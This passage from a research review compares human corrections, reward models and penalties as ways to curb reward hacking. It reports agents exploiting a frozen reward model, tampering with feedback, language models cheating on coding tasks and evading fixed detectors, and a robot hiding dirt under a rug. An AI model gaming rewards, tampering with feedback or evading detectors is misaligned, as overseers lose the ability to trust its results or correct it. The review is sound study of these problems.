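People have to keep improving the reward while the agent learns. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent on it. The predicted score kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed. A person who keeps giving feedback during training can notice such an exploit and correct the model. PBRR also uses feedback during training to correct the reward, so improving a reward and correcting an agent are not always alternatives.

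A better reward model may not stop an agent from interfering with the feedback, which Leike and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Uesato and colleagues' apple-collecting world offers a rare direct comparison of tampering under corrections and under reward. DAgger tampered far less often than ordinary reinforcement learning, but the agent could not alter DAgger's labels. When the agent could not alter the reward either, reinforcement learning tampered about as rarely as DAgger and collected slightly more apples. Protecting the reward thus reduced tampering about as much as replacing it with demonstrated actions.

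Scalar reward can also teach an agent to do things its teacher can't, because the teacher only has to recognise a good result. It is also easier to apply at scale. Once a reward model has learned from a sample of human judgements, it can score millions of steps, while Dharna and colleagues note that collecting human feedback at every step would be slow and expensive.

Developers can penalise an exploit when they can detect it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports experiments in which language models lost a fixed amount of reward each time they were caught cheating during training. With larger penalties, one seven-billion-parameter model's rate of cheating fell from 38 to 15 per cent on one set of unfamiliar programming problems and from 14 to 3 per cent on another. Performance on the real task kept improving during training.

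Another fix removed every example of cheating from the data the model first learned to imitate, and cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Both fixes require a way to tell which answers cheat, and an agent may learn to evade a fixed detector, as Uesato and colleagues' agents did. Even so, the MONA paper prefers correcting the reward as long as people can still detect most of the gaming, although its own agents gamed less than agents rewarded for outcomes.

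### A penalty that measures the gap exactly

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) closes part of a known gap without human feedback. A robot on a grid of 25 squares should carry four units of dirt to a bin, one at a time. A cheap sensor rewards it for squares that do not look dirty, so the robot can also earn reward by covering dirt with a rug. When Osei trained the robot on this reward, it covered two units and delivered none.

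Osei then charged the robot for each unit it covered and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. The robot must have delivered, covered or kept every unit that is no longer visible, so over a whole episode

gain on the sensor = units delivered + units charged for.

The charge therefore equals the difference between the sensor's reading and what the robot has achieved. If a designer stopped every episode before the robot had incurred more than K charges, the number of units delivered could never fall more than K below the sensor's gain. Osei proved this guarantee but did not test the strict limit. In the experiment, each charge only subtracted 2 from the robot's reward.

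The trained robot no longer used the rug and delivered two units, with the same final sensor reading as before. It also picked up a third unit that it never delivered, so it still earned some credit for work it had not done. Osei attributes the shortfall to the robot not yet having learned efficient delivery routes. Discounting may also have contributed, because picking up dirt earns 1 immediately, while a penalty of 2 at least 14 steps away counts for less than 1 at the robot's discount factor of 0.95.

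Besides the added penalty, the second robot had 800 training episodes instead of 500, and half of its training data came from a program that cleaned honestly. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the first robot. The experiment used only one layout.

The more basic limitation is that Osei designed the charge around two known exploits. If the robot could also cover the sensor, the equation would no longer hold and the charge would miss the problem. A person watching the robot might notice at once, which is the main advantage of a corrector over a fixed rule.

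Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, presents a method for limiting exploits that the designer has not foreseen. It gives less weight to a reward when the agent's own value estimates disagree, or when simulated annotators disagree about what reward an action should get. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in simple grid worlds. However, Singha assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where estimates or annotators disagree. Annotators who share a blind spot will agree with one another, so the method will not use their ratings to reduce the weight of a mistaken reward.

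### What a person's time buys

HIL-SERL raised success on the dashboard task from 0 to 100 per cent and took roughly an hour more of a person's time than training without corrections, assuming nobody had to watch the robot during that training. The robot trained without corrections was given 200 demonstrations, which take up to 67 minutes because each run lasts at most 20 seconds. HIL-SERL used 20 demonstrations, which take up to 7 minutes, and then two hours of training with a person ready to step in.

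For the memory card task, with runs of at most 10 seconds and an hour and a half of training, the extra time for corrections also comes to about an hour. The corrections raised success from 48 to 100 per cent. In the pan task, demonstrations and reward were enough, so an hour of corrections would not have helped. These estimates exclude the time needed to reset the equipment.

The learner's use of human help mattered as much as the amount. On the dashboard and memory card tasks, HG-DAgger had about as much help as HIL-SERL but succeeded in only 41 and 29 per cent of trials, respectively. HG-DAgger imitated the corrections, while HIL-SERL also used them to find and maximise a reward.

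Longer tasks take more time to supervise. In a third RECAP experiment, a robot assembled cardboard boxes. Each round included 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an expert ready to intervene. At up to ten minutes an attempt, the supervised part alone could take 60 hours. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. The collar experiment needed up to 33 hours of robot time per round, but people only had to label the results and reset the shirt. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison of the gains, but labelling a finished shirt takes far less attention than standing by to correct each fold.

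Preferences can also take a long time to give. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count how many their method needs, but not how long a person would take to give them. A run in their insulin task has 5,760 steps, so comparing two runs could mean carefully reading two long medical records. Metz and colleagues likewise used 10,000 examples of each type of feedback, without accounting for the extra time a person needs to produce a better attempt instead of a rating.

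Correcting text can take little extra effort, as CH-Wang and colleagues found when people highlighted phrases they disliked. Anyone who has already read a paragraph can quickly point out a fault in it, but a robot's supervisor has to be there when the mistake happens.
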